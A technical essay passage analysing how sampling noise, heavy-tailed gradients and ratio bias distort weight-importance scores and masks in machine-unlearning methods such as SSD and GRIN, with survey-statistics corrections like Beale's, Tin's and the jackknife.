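Weights like P may be common in this application. If the retain set is a general encyclopedia, few of its passages are about biology. A weight that handles ordinary biology would have large gradients on those passages and small ones elsewhere. A retain sample with no biology passages would make this weight seem to matter only for the virology papers in the forget set. The largest errors would then affect the harmless knowledge that is closest to the hazardous kind and already the hardest to preserve.

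Averaging a batch before squaring, the mistake in the SSD code, makes the gradients closer to normal but leaves fewer of them. For a weight with an average gradient of zero and a kurtosis of κ, *N* examples in batches of *B* give an importance estimate with a relative variance of

$$\frac{2B + \kappa - 3}{N}$$

Without batching, the relative variance is (κ − 1)/*N*, where κ is the kurtosis of the gradients and *N* is the number of examples. Batching always reduces precision. With 500 examples, batches of 64 raise the relative standard deviation from 6% to about 50% if the gradients are normal, and from 44% to 67% if their kurtosis is 100.

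### Ratios of absolute mean gradients

GRIN divides one absolute mean gradient by another, which produces a different kind of error. Large positive and negative gradients can happen to cancel, leaving a mean close to zero, whereas a mean-squared gradient is close to zero only if nearly all the gradients in the sample are small.

Suppose a weight's true average gradient is zero on both sets. The two sample averages then consist entirely of noise. With a hundred or so examples, they are close to normal even if the individual gradients aren't: a kurtosis of 100 falls to 3.8 when we average 128 of them. The ratio of two independent normal variables with means of zero follows a Cauchy distribution, and taking absolute values gives a half-Cauchy distribution. If *s* is the ratio of their standard deviations, the probability of a score above *t* is

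$$P(S > t) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{s}{t}\right)$$

For large *t*, the probability of a value above *t* falls only in proportion to 1/*t*. Values ten times as large are about a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of values adds about the same amount to the average. The distribution therefore has no finite mean, and we can't express its error as a percentage bias.

Adding data doesn't help if both samples grow by the same factor. For weights with no average effect on either set, going from 128 to 12,800 examples in each set makes both averages ten times smaller, so their ratio has the same distribution as before. If the two standard deviations are equal, 0.64% of these weights score above 100 by chance, or about 45 million in a model with seven billion of them.

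Squaring before averaging almost eliminates this problem. If the gradients are normally distributed and the true ratio is 1, only about 2,300 of seven billion weights would have a mean-squared ratio above 100, even with eight examples in each set.

How often GRIN's scores behave this badly depends on how close the true averages are to zero. Misery, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *Looking elsewhere*, a paper about simulating quantum systems with neural networks, use a measure that also applies here. The signal-to-noise ratio of an average gradient is

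$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the true average and σ is the standard deviation of the individual gradients. Below 1, noise dominates. If μ is a tenth of σ, 100 examples are enough to reach 1, but if it is a hundredth of σ, it takes 10,000. More data do help in these cases, because the noise shrinks while μ stays the same. Once the retain average is three standard errors from zero, the chance of estimating it within a hundredth of a standard error of zero falls from 0.8% to 0.009%.

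The denominator is likely to have a low signal-to-noise ratio, because training pushes average gradients towards zero on the training data as a whole, and a broad retain set resembles that data. When Molchanov and colleagues removed parts of image networks, they tried scoring a group of weights by summing the weights' estimated effects on the loss and squaring the sum. For large groups, this score had a very low correlation with true importance, which they attribute to average gradients tending to zero at the end of training.

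The forget average may be further from zero. Kim and colleagues' test of the undamped ratio of absolute means also suggests that noise doesn't always overwhelm the signal. When the forget set was 1% of the data, this ratio led to better forgetting than FILA's ratio with all three training losses they tried. When the forget set was 10%, it did better with one loss and worse with two. Comparing the ratio with random scores would test more directly whether noise overwhelms the signal.

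### What damping does to the error

Anjarlekar and Pombra chose the 5th percentile for GRIN's damping constant by experiment. Suppose that the average retain gradients all follow one normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The 5th percentile of their absolute values is then 0.063*s*, so the score can't exceed

$$\frac{|\bar g_i^f|}{0.063\,s} \approx 16\,\frac{|\bar g_i^f|}{s}$$

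Damping limits the otherwise unlimited multiplier on the forget gradient to about 16, in units of *s*. If the forget averages have the same standard deviation, a damped score above 100 would require a forget average more than six standard deviations from zero and a retain average very close to zero. Among seven billion weights, we would expect none to score above 100 with damping, compared with 45 million without it. The limit stays at 16 for any sample size, because the percentile shrinks along with the averages.

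Damping, however, biases the score towards weights with large gradients overall. Suppose a damping constant of 0.5 is added to the denominator, and two weights both have a true ratio of 10. If one has average gradients of 10 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, its damped score is 10/1.5, or 6.7. If the other has averages of 1 and 0.1, its score is 1/0.6, or 1.7. Dividing was meant to cancel such differences in overall gradient size, but with damping it does so only partly. More data wouldn't correct this bias, which would remain even if the developer knew both averages exactly.

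A single damping constant also protects weights unequally, because typical gradient sizes differ between layers and between weights in the same layer. For a weight whose gradients are 100 times larger than usual on both sets, the multiplier can reach 1,600 in that weight's own units. The chance that noise alone gives it a score above 100 is 0.59%, hardly less than the 0.64% without damping. Damping therefore suppresses high scores caused by noise mainly among weights with ordinary or small gradients. A separate constant for each layer would make the protection more even between layers, but not within a layer.

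### More factors, more noise

VILA's shortcut also adds noise because it multiplies adapter variances, so its score combines four estimates instead of two. For normally distributed gradients and 128 examples in each set, the standard deviation rises from 18% to about 26% if the errors in the two factors are independent. But both factors come from the same passages, so an unusual passage is likely to affect them in the same direction. If their errors always match, the standard deviation is about 39% and the bias is about 6.5%.

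Kim and colleagues give the adapter eight inner dimensions for their hazardous-knowledge tests. Their derivation adds up one product per dimension, which would average out some of the noise if errors in different dimensions were independent. But the adapter's gradients also depend on its random starting values, so two runs on identical data can give different scores. A larger forget set wouldn't remove that variation.

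### Counting independent examples

The formulas assume that examples are independent, so *n* is usually smaller than the number of tokens. Cha and colleagues' 32 passages of 200 tokens contain 6,400 tokens, but a method that squares one gradient per passage has only 32 observations. Longer passages don't increase *n*. Averaging over more tokens can bring the kurtosis of a passage's gradient closer to 3, but if the average gradient is zero, this only lowers *c*² towards 2.

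A developer could square each token's gradient separately to get 6,400 observations, although this would change what the score measures. The observations still wouldn't be independent, because tokens in the same passage share a subject, a vocabulary and an author, and the model predicts each one partly from those before it. A weight that matters for one sentence about a virus probably matters for the next.

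Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Suppose there are *n* documents with *k* observations each, and the squared gradients of two observations from the same document have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent observations that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 32 passages of 200 tokens each and a correlation of 0.05 between observations from the same passage, the 6,400 observations are worth about 580 independent ones. Lengthening the passages could not raise that number above 32/0.05, or 640. If the correlation is 0.2, the 6,400 observations are worth about 160.

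The formula also applies to passages cut from the same document. This case matters more in practice because a forget set of scientific papers can easily contain many such passages. If 128 passages come from only eight papers and the correlation is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 23 independent passages. If the retain set has the same structure, the standard deviation for normal gradients rises from 18% to over 40%. These correlations are invented, and the real ones will differ between weights. A weight that responds to punctuation may behave similarly in every paper, while one that responds to the name of a particular virus may matter in only one of the eight. Spreading the same number of passages over more documents would reduce the error without extra computation.

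### What researchers have measured

To use these results on a real model, we need the kurtosis of individual weights' gradients on individual passages, for both the forget set and the retain set. Researchers who study training methods have recently examined gradient noise in language models, but they measured other quantities.

Most of them report a tail index instead of kurtosis. An index of 2 corresponds to a normal distribution, and lower values mean heavier tails. The usual estimator assumes a family of distributions in which any index below 2 implies infinite variance. If a weight's gradients followed such a distribution, its true mean-squared gradient would be infinite, and the estimate would tend to keep growing as the developer added examples. The mean over a finite collection of text is always finite, but the few largest gradients could still dominate the estimate at any practical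 sample size.

The most detailed measurements come from *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026). They computed gradients at eight training checkpoints of a language model with 287 million weights, using 32 batches of 256 text sequences. The tail index was close to 2 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for one type of matrix in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

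These figures could overstate or understate how heavy-tailed the gradients of single weights are. Zhang and Lin pooled all the weights in a matrix, and pooling can create heavy tails. If 99% of weights have normal gradients with a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have normal gradients with a standard deviation of 10, the pooled kurtosis is about 77, even though each weight's own kurtosis is 3. Batching makes the tails lighter. If a weight's gradients have a kurtosis of 100 on single sequences, averages over 256 sequences have a kurtosis of 3.4. The index near 2 in the attention layers therefore doesn't rule out heavy-tailed gradients on single sequences.

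Looking at weights one at a time avoids the pooling problem. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) plotted gradient noise for randomly chosen weights of nanoGPT, a small language model, in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, and found heavier tails than in a normal distribution. But those plots show the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything, and the gradients again came from batches.

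Other evidence is less direct. Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, trained a 70-million-weight language model with nine versions of an optimizer. Their theory predicts that raising one setting should improve results up to a point that depends on the tail index. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 40.2 to 34.5 as they raised the setting from 2 to 3, then leveled off at around 33. They consider this consistent with an index of about 1.5, but the leveling off could have other causes. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses batches of only four examples, which average out less of the variation. But it compares a heavy-tailed model with the overall length of the gradient error, a single number that combines all the trained weights.

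None of this gives the kurtosis for single weights and single passages in a large trained model. At least some weights seem likely to have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the 18% for 128 examples is probably too low for them. It is unknown how many weights resemble P, which has a 29-fold average error.

Developers could estimate kurtosis on their own models by adding up fourth powers of the gradients along with the squares, but the estimate can be far too low. The kurtosis of a sample, measured around zero, can't exceed the number of examples, so 128 passages can't give an estimate of 1,000 even if that is the true value. And when a sample misses all of weight P's large gradients, every gradient in it is 0.1 or −0.1, so the sample kurtosis is 1. That implies the denominator has no sampling error, although the score is 101 times too high.

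## What noise does to the selection of top-scoring weights

A mask depends on which weights score highest, so an error in a score matters only if it moves the weight across the cutoff. A bias shared by all weights doesn't change their ranking, so the top 1% stays the same. The bias matters a little more when the cutoff is a fixed threshold. With only eight retain examples and normally distributed gradients, the bias is 33%, so a threshold of 10 works, on average, like a threshold of 7.5 on unbiased scores.

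Bias changes the ranking when it differs between weights. Weight P from the previous section scores 101 times too high whenever the retain sample misses P's rare large gradients. If P's true ratio is 1, it then outranks an accurately measured weight with a true ratio of 20.

Rescaling the scores afterwards can't correct a wrong order and can make it worse. Lanyon and colleagues describe a step in the loss-free variant of SSD that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, so that layers with naturally large gradients don't dominate the mask. All weights in a layer share the same divisor, but it differs between layers, and it is the score that noise is most likely to have inflated. Suppose the highest true ratio in each of two layers is 20, but noise produces a false 2,000 in one of them. After the division, the weight with a ratio of 20 scores 0.01 in that layer and 1 in the other.

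### The winner's curse

Even if every score were unbiased, the selected scores would be too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A weight can reach the top because its true ratio is high, because its forget importance was overestimated, or because its retain importance was underestimated, and the weights at the very top are usually there for more than one of these reasons. A language model has billions of candidate weights, and according to *The projack*, a paper on correcting the winner's curse in genetics, the bias can already be extreme when researchers choose among thousands or millions of candidates.

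We can calculate the size of the effect if both the true log ratios and their errors follow normal distributions. Let *T* be a weight's true log ratio, *X* the observed one, and μ the average over all weights. If the true values have variance τ² and the errors have variance *s*², then

$$E[T \mid X] = \mu + r\,(X-\mu), \qquad r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The factor *r* is the reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects true differences between weights. If the typical ratio is 1 and the reliability is 0.5, a weight with an observed ratio of 100 has an expected true log ratio half as large as the observed one, which corresponds to a ratio of 10. At a reliability of 0.9, it corresponds to 63. When both importances are equally noisy, they contribute equally to this error, so at a reliability of 0.5 the forget importance is typically about 3.2 times too large and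 the retain importance about 3.2 times too small.

The size of the bias depends on the normal assumption. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes a correction that needs no assumption about how the true values are distributed. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, this correction depends on how steeply the density of the observed scores falls. Suppose that the number of weights with a score above *t* falls in proportion to 1/*t*², a much longer tail than that of a normal distribution. The high scores are then inflated by the same factor, *e* raised to the power 2*s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the log errors. They are 8% too high if *s* is 0.2, but 7.4 times too high if *s* is 1. A long tail of true high scores therefore makes the winner's curse milder, provided the noise is small.

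So far, every weight's score has been equally noisy. When the noise varies, the mask includes too many of the noisiest weights. Henderson and Newton (2013) explain in *Making the cut* that sampling fluctuations more easily push high-variance candidates into the tails, so ranking by the raw estimate puts too many of them at the top.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly noise can affect the selection. The true log ratios have a standard deviation of 1 for all weights. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for 90% of the weights, about what 100 examples per set give with normally distributed gradients, and 2 for the other 10%. The noisier 10% would then fill 87% of a mask that selects the top 1%, although those weights are no more specific to the forget set than the rest.

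### False positives at a fixed threshold

SSD applies a fixed threshold, which Foster and colleagues usually set to 10, so we can ask how many unrelated weights (those whose true ratio is 1) would pass by chance.

With a single forget example, the forget importance is one squared gradient. If the gradients are normal with a mean of zero and the denominator is exact, a weight passes when its gradient is more than √10, or 3.16, standard deviations from zero. This has a probability of 0.16%, or 11 million weights out of seven billion. More forget examples quickly reduce this number, but only if the retain set is large. The table gives the expected number of false positives among seven billion unrelated weights, derived from the chi-squared and F distributions.

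| Forget examples | Exact retain importance | Same number of retain examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 million | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 320,000 | 640 million |
| 4 | 300 | 160 million |
| 8 | fewer than 1 | 13 million |
| 32 | fewer than 1 | 12 |

Eight forget examples are enough to filter out unrelated weights if the denominator is exact. If the denominator is also estimated from eight examples, about 0.19% of unrelated weights still pass, because the estimate is sometimes far too small.

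False positives return when gradients are heavy-tailed. Suppose that an unrelated weight has P's distribution of gradients on both sets. In a forget set of eight passages, a single large gradient pushes the ratio past 10, and 7.7% of such samples contain at least one. With 32 passages, four large gradients are needed, and the probability falls to 0.03%. The retain set again causes more false positives. A retain sample of 128 passages has a 28% chance of containing no large gradient, and every such sample produces a false positive, even if the forget importance is exact. If one weight in a thousand behaved like P, about two million of seven billion weights would pass for this reason alone. Raising the retain sample to 1,000 passages would cut the probability to 0.004%.

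Researchers do run SSD on single examples. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on pairs of colors and shapes, such as a red circle, and used 20 configurations, most of them unlearning methods, to try to remove one pair at a time. Their version of SSD compares one record's squared gradient with ten times the average over all records. They counted a removal as successful if their test detected it in at least 90% of trials and rarely raised a false alarm when a different pair was removed. Retraining succeeded for every pair. SSD succeeded for none, and the test detected its removals in about 2% of trials, the same rate as for an unedited model.

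With 16 pairs, the high threshold could explain why SSD failed. The denominator includes the target record, so a weight reaches a score of 10 only if it matters 25 times as much for the target as for the other pairs on average. With 256 pairs, it needs to matter only 10.4 times as much, yet SSD still had no measurable effect. That network has about 10,500 weights, and about 16 of them would be selected by chance if the gradients were normally distributed. The experiment therefore confirms that people use SSD with a single example, but it gives no sign that false positives did damage there.

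A developer can also create this case by accident if their code averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them. If a forget set of 32 passages fits in one batch, its scores then have the same false-positive rate as scores from a single example.

For larger forget sets, normally distributed noise is too weak to explain the masks that SSD produces. When Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from a CIFAR-100 classifier, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights, about 190,000 of 11 million. Even if their code reduced the 500 rocket images to eight batch averages, normally distributed noise should push no unrelated weights past the threshold. The weights that SSD changed passed because their true ratios were high or because the noise was far from normal.

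The thresholds for language models have been much lower. When Li and colleagues adapted SSD for their WMDP tests, they searched values from 0.1 to 5. About half of unrelated weights pass a threshold of 1, and almost all pass 0.1 unless the forget set is tiny. A method with such a low threshold edits a large part of the model, and its false positives come more from the threshold than from the noise.

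### Subtracting two similar scores

A top-1% rule has no fixed score threshold, so it always selects the same number of weights. The reliability of that selection depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Noise can do the most harm to a ratio in this respect, even when both importance estimates look accurate.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference: log forget importance minus log retain importance. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades, because they often subtract a person's score before a treatment from the score after it. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula for two scores with the same spread and independent errors. In the terms used here,

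$$r_D = \frac{r_f + r_r - 2\rho}{2-2\rho}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_r$ are the reliabilities of the log forget and log retain importances, ρ is the observed correlation between them across weights, and $r_D$ is the reliability of the log ratio.

Suppose the two log importances each have a reliability of 0.95, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If we scale each to have a variance of 1, 0.05 of that variance is error. The log ratio is the difference between them, so its variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.1. Half of the log ratio's variance is therefore noise, and its reliability is 0.5.

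Dividing one importance by the other is meant to cancel what they have in common, but that shared part is real variation, so removing it shrinks the signal and leaves all of the noise. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tests, makes the same point about subtracting a person's baseline. The loss of reliability can be severe. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of words that may spell a different color. Average reaction times in the separate conditions had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, while scores that compared one condition with another had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25.

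More data makes the scores more reliable, but a large improvement takes many more examples. Nine times as many examples in both sets would cut the error variance in the log ratio from 0.1 to 0.011. The true variance would stay at 0.1, so the reliability would rise to 0.9. Reaching 0.95 would take 19 times the data. Enlarging only the retain set, which is usually easier, can't raise the reliability above 0.67, because the forget set would still contribute an error variance of 0.05.

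Whether real scores are in this situation depends on the correlation and on the reliability of each importance. Indirect evidence suggests that the correlation is high. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) found that the ranking of weights by estimated importance stayed largely stable as a model learned a series of tasks. Research on safety training has measured the overlap between components that matter for refusing harmful requests and those that matter for ordinary use. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found large overlaps between the top 5% of each in some layers of a Llama 2 model, and *LED-Merging* (2025) found substantial overlaps between the top 20% in most layers of Llama 3 models. In both papers, the overlap was greater in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers. If hazardous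 knowledge follows the same pattern, ratio scores should be less reliable in the attention layers.

The closest measurement of how reliable each importance is comes from Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*. They computed mean-squared gradients for BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a text collection of about 100 million words and on parts of it. Among the top 5% of weights, estimates from 1% of the text had an average correlation of 0.92 with estimates from the full collection. With 0.1% of the text, the average correlation was 0.76.

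Sharma and colleagues conclude that 1% to 5% of the text is enough for a reliable estimate. That is probably true for their purpose, deciding how strongly to regularize each layer, but it may not be true for a ratio. If we treat the full-data values as the truth, squaring the correlations gives reliabilities of about 0.85 and 0.57. Two importances that each have a reliability of 0.85 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other would give a log ratio with a reliability of only 0.25. Even 0.1% of that collection is about 100,000 words, more than ten times as much text as a forget set of 32 passages with 200 tokens each. These reliabilities are rough, since they describe only the top weights and are based on raw importances instead of logarithms.

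Zimmerman objects to this line of argument, saying that difference scores aren't inherently unreliable and that the belief that they are rests on misleading assumptions about the values in the formula. Mohiyeddini agrees that differences can be reliable if their true values vary a lot compared with the errors. The same applies to ratio scores. With 32 normally distributed gradients per set, a reliability of 0.95 means that the log importances have a true standard deviation of about 1.1. The correlation of 0.9 then implies that the true log ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.35, so most weights have a ratio within a factor of 1.4 of the typical one. If the true ratios varied by a typical factor of 3, 32 passages would already give a reliability of about 0.9.

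The amount of data needed therefore depends on how specialized the weights are, which nobody seems to have measured for hazardous knowledge. In the example, raising the reliability to 0.9 would take 288 passages in each set if the gradients are normally distributed, but about 14,000 if their kurtosis is 100. Consistent with the pessimistic case, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that masks of safety weights from different datasets agreed less after they removed the weights that also matter for ordinary use.

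Low reliability over all weights also doesn't rule out finding a few extreme ones. If a thousand weights had true ratios of 1,000 and all the others were close to 1, those thousand would stand out even though most of the variation in scores was noise. The formula describes the average quality of the ranking, but a developer who edits only the highest-scoring weights needs to know about the tail of the distribution.

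### Small masks and large masks

Mask density determines how much of the noise ends up in the mask. We can derive this for the normal model by calculating the share of selected weights that truly belong in a mask of that size.

| Mask density | Correct at reliability 0.5 | Correct at reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 57% | 82% |
| 1% | 27% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 59% |

At a reliability of 0.5, five out of six weights in the smallest mask are not in the true top 0.1%. The mask is still far better than a random one, in which only one weight in 1,000 would be, and many of the wrongly selected weights are close to the cutoff. The average selected weight has a true log ratio 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is about where the true top 1% begins. This mask would work reasonably well for a developer who wants weights that are fairly specific to virology, but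 not for one who needs the exact weights that store a set of facts.

The wrongly selected weights are near misses only if all weights have equal noise. In the invented model where a tenth of the weights are noisier, those weights take up 87% of a top-1% mask, but only 17% of a top-20% mask and 10% of a top-50% mask, the last being the same as their share of all weights. Sharma and colleagues measured a similar weakness among the highest-scoring weights in BERT. For the top 0.25% of weights, the correlation between estimates from 0.1% of the text and from all of it was only 0.29, compared with 0.76 for the top 5%. The correlation varied widely between layers.

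A good overall ranking does not guarantee a good small mask either, because a few irrelevant weights with very high scores can fill the mask while hardly affecting the ranking's overall accuracy. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) proves a limit on choosing training examples, but its counting argument holds for any ranked list. Suppose that 1% of weights are relevant, and that a score ranks a random relevant weight above a random irrelevant one 99% of the time. In the worst case, only 0.5% of the weights in a top-1% mask are relevant. If half of all weights are relevant and the mask selects half, the same accuracy guarantees that at least 90% of the selected weights are relevant.

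Sampling noise therefore explains failures of small masks much better than failures of large ones. At GRIN's mask densities of 20% to 80%, the cutoff falls in the middle of the distribution, where many weights have similar scores, so most mistakes swap one weight of middling importance for another.

A large mask also causes problems, because it includes many weights that the model needs for other things. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the density from 0.5% to 10% in a language model while keeping the scoring rule fixed. As the density rose, its measure of retained forget-set knowledge fell from 0.163 to 0.038, but general usefulness fell from 0.544 to 0.143. The compromise was a density of 3%, which lowered the first measure to 0.062, close to the target of 0.060, and kept the second above 0.4. At 3%, the mask still draws only on the tail of the scores, where the ranking is least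 trustworthy.

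## Correcting the bias and putting an interval on the ratio

Survey statisticians developed most of the standard corrections for biased ratios in the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose they want the average population of a country's cities in 1930 and already have every city's figure for 1920. They visit a sample of cities, divide the sample's 1930 average by the same cities' 1920 average, and multiply this ratio by the known 1920 average for all cities. Cities that were large in 1920 are usually large in 1930, so the ratio varies less between samples than the 1930 average alone.

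Gradient scores have no such pairs. A virology passage in the forget set isn't paired with any particular encyclopedia passage in the retain set, and the two samples can have different sizes. The survey formulas still work but become simpler, and one of them is no longer needed.

### Average first, then divide

There are two obvious ways to estimate a ratio from pairs: divide one average by the other, or average the ratios of the individual pairs. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011) compared them for a machine that counts isotopes in repeated cycles. Chemists usually averaged the ratios from the cycles, and many believed that dividing the total counts gave the same answer. If the expected count in the denominator is 100 per cycle, the average of ratios is about 1% too high, regardless of the number of cycles. Dividing the totals reduces the bias to 0.01%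 after 100 cycles.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with gradients by computing a score for each batch of eight forget and eight retain passages, then averaging the scores. With normally distributed gradients, the result is 33% too high on average, whether there are 16 batches or 16,000. Pooling 16 such batches before dividing reduces the bias to 1.6%. With only one passage of each kind per ratio, the average has no finite expected value, because a normally distributed gradient in the denominator is too often close to zero.

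Worthley (1967), in *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators*, calculated the exact errors for every possible sample of four from three small invented populations. The average of ratios had a mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) 6 to 55 times larger than that of the ratio of averages.

### Beale's and Tin's corrections

Let *y* be a weight's squared gradient on a forget example and *x* its squared gradient on a retain example, so that the plain score is $\hat R = \bar y/\bar x$. For *n* pairs from a large population, Beale (1962) and Tin (1965) proposed

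$$\hat R_{\text{Beale}} = \hat R\,\frac{1+\dfrac{s_{xy}}{n\,\bar x\,\bar y}}{1+\dfrac{s_x^2}{n\,\bar x^2}}, \qquad \hat R_{\text{Tin}} = \hat R\left(1+\frac{s_{xy}}{n\,\bar x\,\bar y}-\frac{s_x^2}{n\,\bar x^2}\right)$$

where $s_x^2$ is the sample variance of *x* and $s_{xy}$ is the sample covariance, which measures how far *x* and *y* rise and fall together. Both formulas estimate the leading term of the bias from the sample and remove it.

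With separate samples the covariance is zero, and only the *m* retain examples cause bias. Writing $\hat c_r^2$ for $s_x^2/\bar x^2$, the sample version of the squared coefficient of variation, we get

$$\hat R_{\text{Beale}} = \frac{\hat R}{1+\hat c_r^2/m}, \qquad \hat R_{\text{Tin}} = \hat R\left(1-\frac{\hat c_r^2}{m}\right)$$

These are cheap to compute, because they take only one more stored number per weight and no more passes through the model.

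The two versions agree closely only when the correction is small. The quantity $\hat c_r^2$ can't exceed *m*, and it reaches *m* when a single retain passage accounts for all of the weight's retain importance. Beale's formula then halves the score, while Tin's sets it to zero, so Beale's is the safer choice for heavy-tailed gradients.

### The jackknife

Quenouille (1956) found a way to reduce bias without a formula for it. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, an estimate from half the sample has twice the bias of an estimate from the full sample. Doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting a half-sample estimate therefore cancels the bias. Durbin (1959) applied this to ratios, using the average of the two halves:

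$$\hat R_{\text{half}} = 2\hat R - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat R_1+\hat R_2\right)$$

The more common version leaves out one example at a time. If $\hat R_{(-j)}$ is the ratio without retain example *j*, then

$$\hat R_{\text{jack}} = m\hat R - \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat R_{(-j)}$$

Survey statisticians leave out one pair at a time. When the forget and retain examples are separate samples, the developer should leave out only retain examples. The forget average is in the numerator, so leaving out each forget example in turn and averaging the resulting ratios gives the original ratio again.

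According to *Statistical Inference* (2016), the jackknife lowers the bias from order 1/*m* to order 1/*m*². For normally distributed gradients with a mean of zero, we can derive the remaining bias exactly. The leave-one-out version is too low by a fraction 4/((*m* − 2)(*m* − 3)). With 32 retain examples, that is 0.5%, while the plain ratio is 6.7% too high. With eight examples, the leave-one-out version is 13% too low, Durbin's version is 33% too low, and the plain ratio is 33% too high.

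If gradients are normal, there is an even simpler correction. Multiplying the plain score by (*m* − 2)/*m* cancels its average inflation exactly.

### Hartley and Ross's unbiased estimator

Hartley and Ross (1954) started from the average of ratios and worked out its bias exactly. The bias equals minus the covariance between each pair's ratio and its *x*, divided by the true average of *x*. The covariance has an unbiased estimate, so they could correct the average of ratios without any approximation. For a large population,

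$$\hat R_{\text{HR}} = \bar r + \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\bar y-\bar r\,\bar x}{\bar X}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the pairs' ratios and $\bar X$ is the true average of *x*.

This formula requires paired observations and the value of $\bar X$, which comes from a census rather than a sample. A developer who knew a weight's true retain importance could divide the forget average by it and get an unbiased ratio without the formula. Pairing passages at random to use the formula would only bring back the unstable ratios of single squared gradients. Even in survey problems, an unbiased estimator can perform poorly. In Worthley's three populations, Hartley and Ross's estimator had a mean squared error 1.8 to 4.6 times that of the plain ratio.

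A developer might do better to match each virology paper in the forget set with a harmless biology paper of similar length and format. If a weight's squared gradients on the two papers have a correlation of 0.5 and equal coefficients of variation, the bias and variance of the plain ratio both fall by half. This matching also changes what the score means, because the denominator would then measure importance for harmless biology instead of general text.

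### One weight, several answers

Suppose a weight has a forget importance of 60, which we treat as exact, and its gradients on eight retain passages are 1, −1, 2, −2, 0, 1, −3 and 2. The squares add up to 24, so the retain importance is 24/8 = 3 and the plain ratio is 60/3 = 20.

For the jackknife, we recompute the ratio with one passage left out at a time. Leaving out the passage with gradient −3 lowers the retain importance to 15/7 and raises the ratio to 28, while leaving out the one with gradient 0 lowers the ratio to 17.5. The eight ratios average 20.41, so the jackknife estimate is 8 × 20 − 7 × 20.41, or 17.1.

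| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 20.0 |
| Beale | 17.9 |
| Tin | 17.6 |
| Jackknife, leaving out one passage | 17.1 |
| Normal-theory factor, 6/8 | 15.0 |

The normal-theory factor makes the largest correction because it assumes a squared coefficient of variation of 2, while the sample value is 0.95. Eight passages are too few to show which value is closer to the truth.

Durbin's version depends on how the developer splits the passages. Separating the first four from the last four gives 19.4, but putting the gradients 1, −1, 0 and 1 in one half gives −5.7, which is impossible for a ratio of squares. Leaving out one passage at a time avoids this arbitrary choice.

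All of these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty. If the gradients are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 5.4 to 43.8.

### When a correction is worth making

To first order, the bias is $c_r/\sqrt m$ times the standard deviation that the retain set contributes. Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, repeats William Cochran's rule that the bias is small compared with the standard error if the denominator's coefficient of variation is below 0.1. When the denominator is an average over a retain set, meeting this threshold requires 200 examples if the gradients are normally distributed and 9,900 if their kurtosis is 100.

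Removing the bias can also increase the variance. In simulations of a ratio of averages, *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating functions* (2020) found that the jackknife reduced the bias markedly. But when *A comparison of estimators of mean and its functions in finite populations* (2023) applied the jackknife to a range of survey estimators, the variance rose so much that the corrected estimates had larger mean squared errors than the originals. Repeating a correction to remove the remaining bias is also risky. *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) shows that repeating a related method, the bootstrap correction, indefinitely can make both bias and variance grow without limit.

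With 32 retain examples, normally distributed gradients and an exact forget importance, the plain ratio has a root mean squared error of 29.3%. Durbin's version also has an error of 29.3%, because its extra variance offsets its lower bias. Multiplying the plain ratio by the normal-theory factor, which is below 1, lowers the error to 26.7% because it reduces the variance as well as the bias. But the factor is the same for every weight, so it doesn't change the ranking.

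Beale's, Tin's and the jackknife corrections adjust each weight's score by a different amount, so they can change the ranking. They correctly lower the scores of weights with high kurtosis, but they estimate how much to lower them from the same noisy sample. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for experimental psychologists, leaves out such corrections because they don't seem to do much better than the plain ratio in practice.

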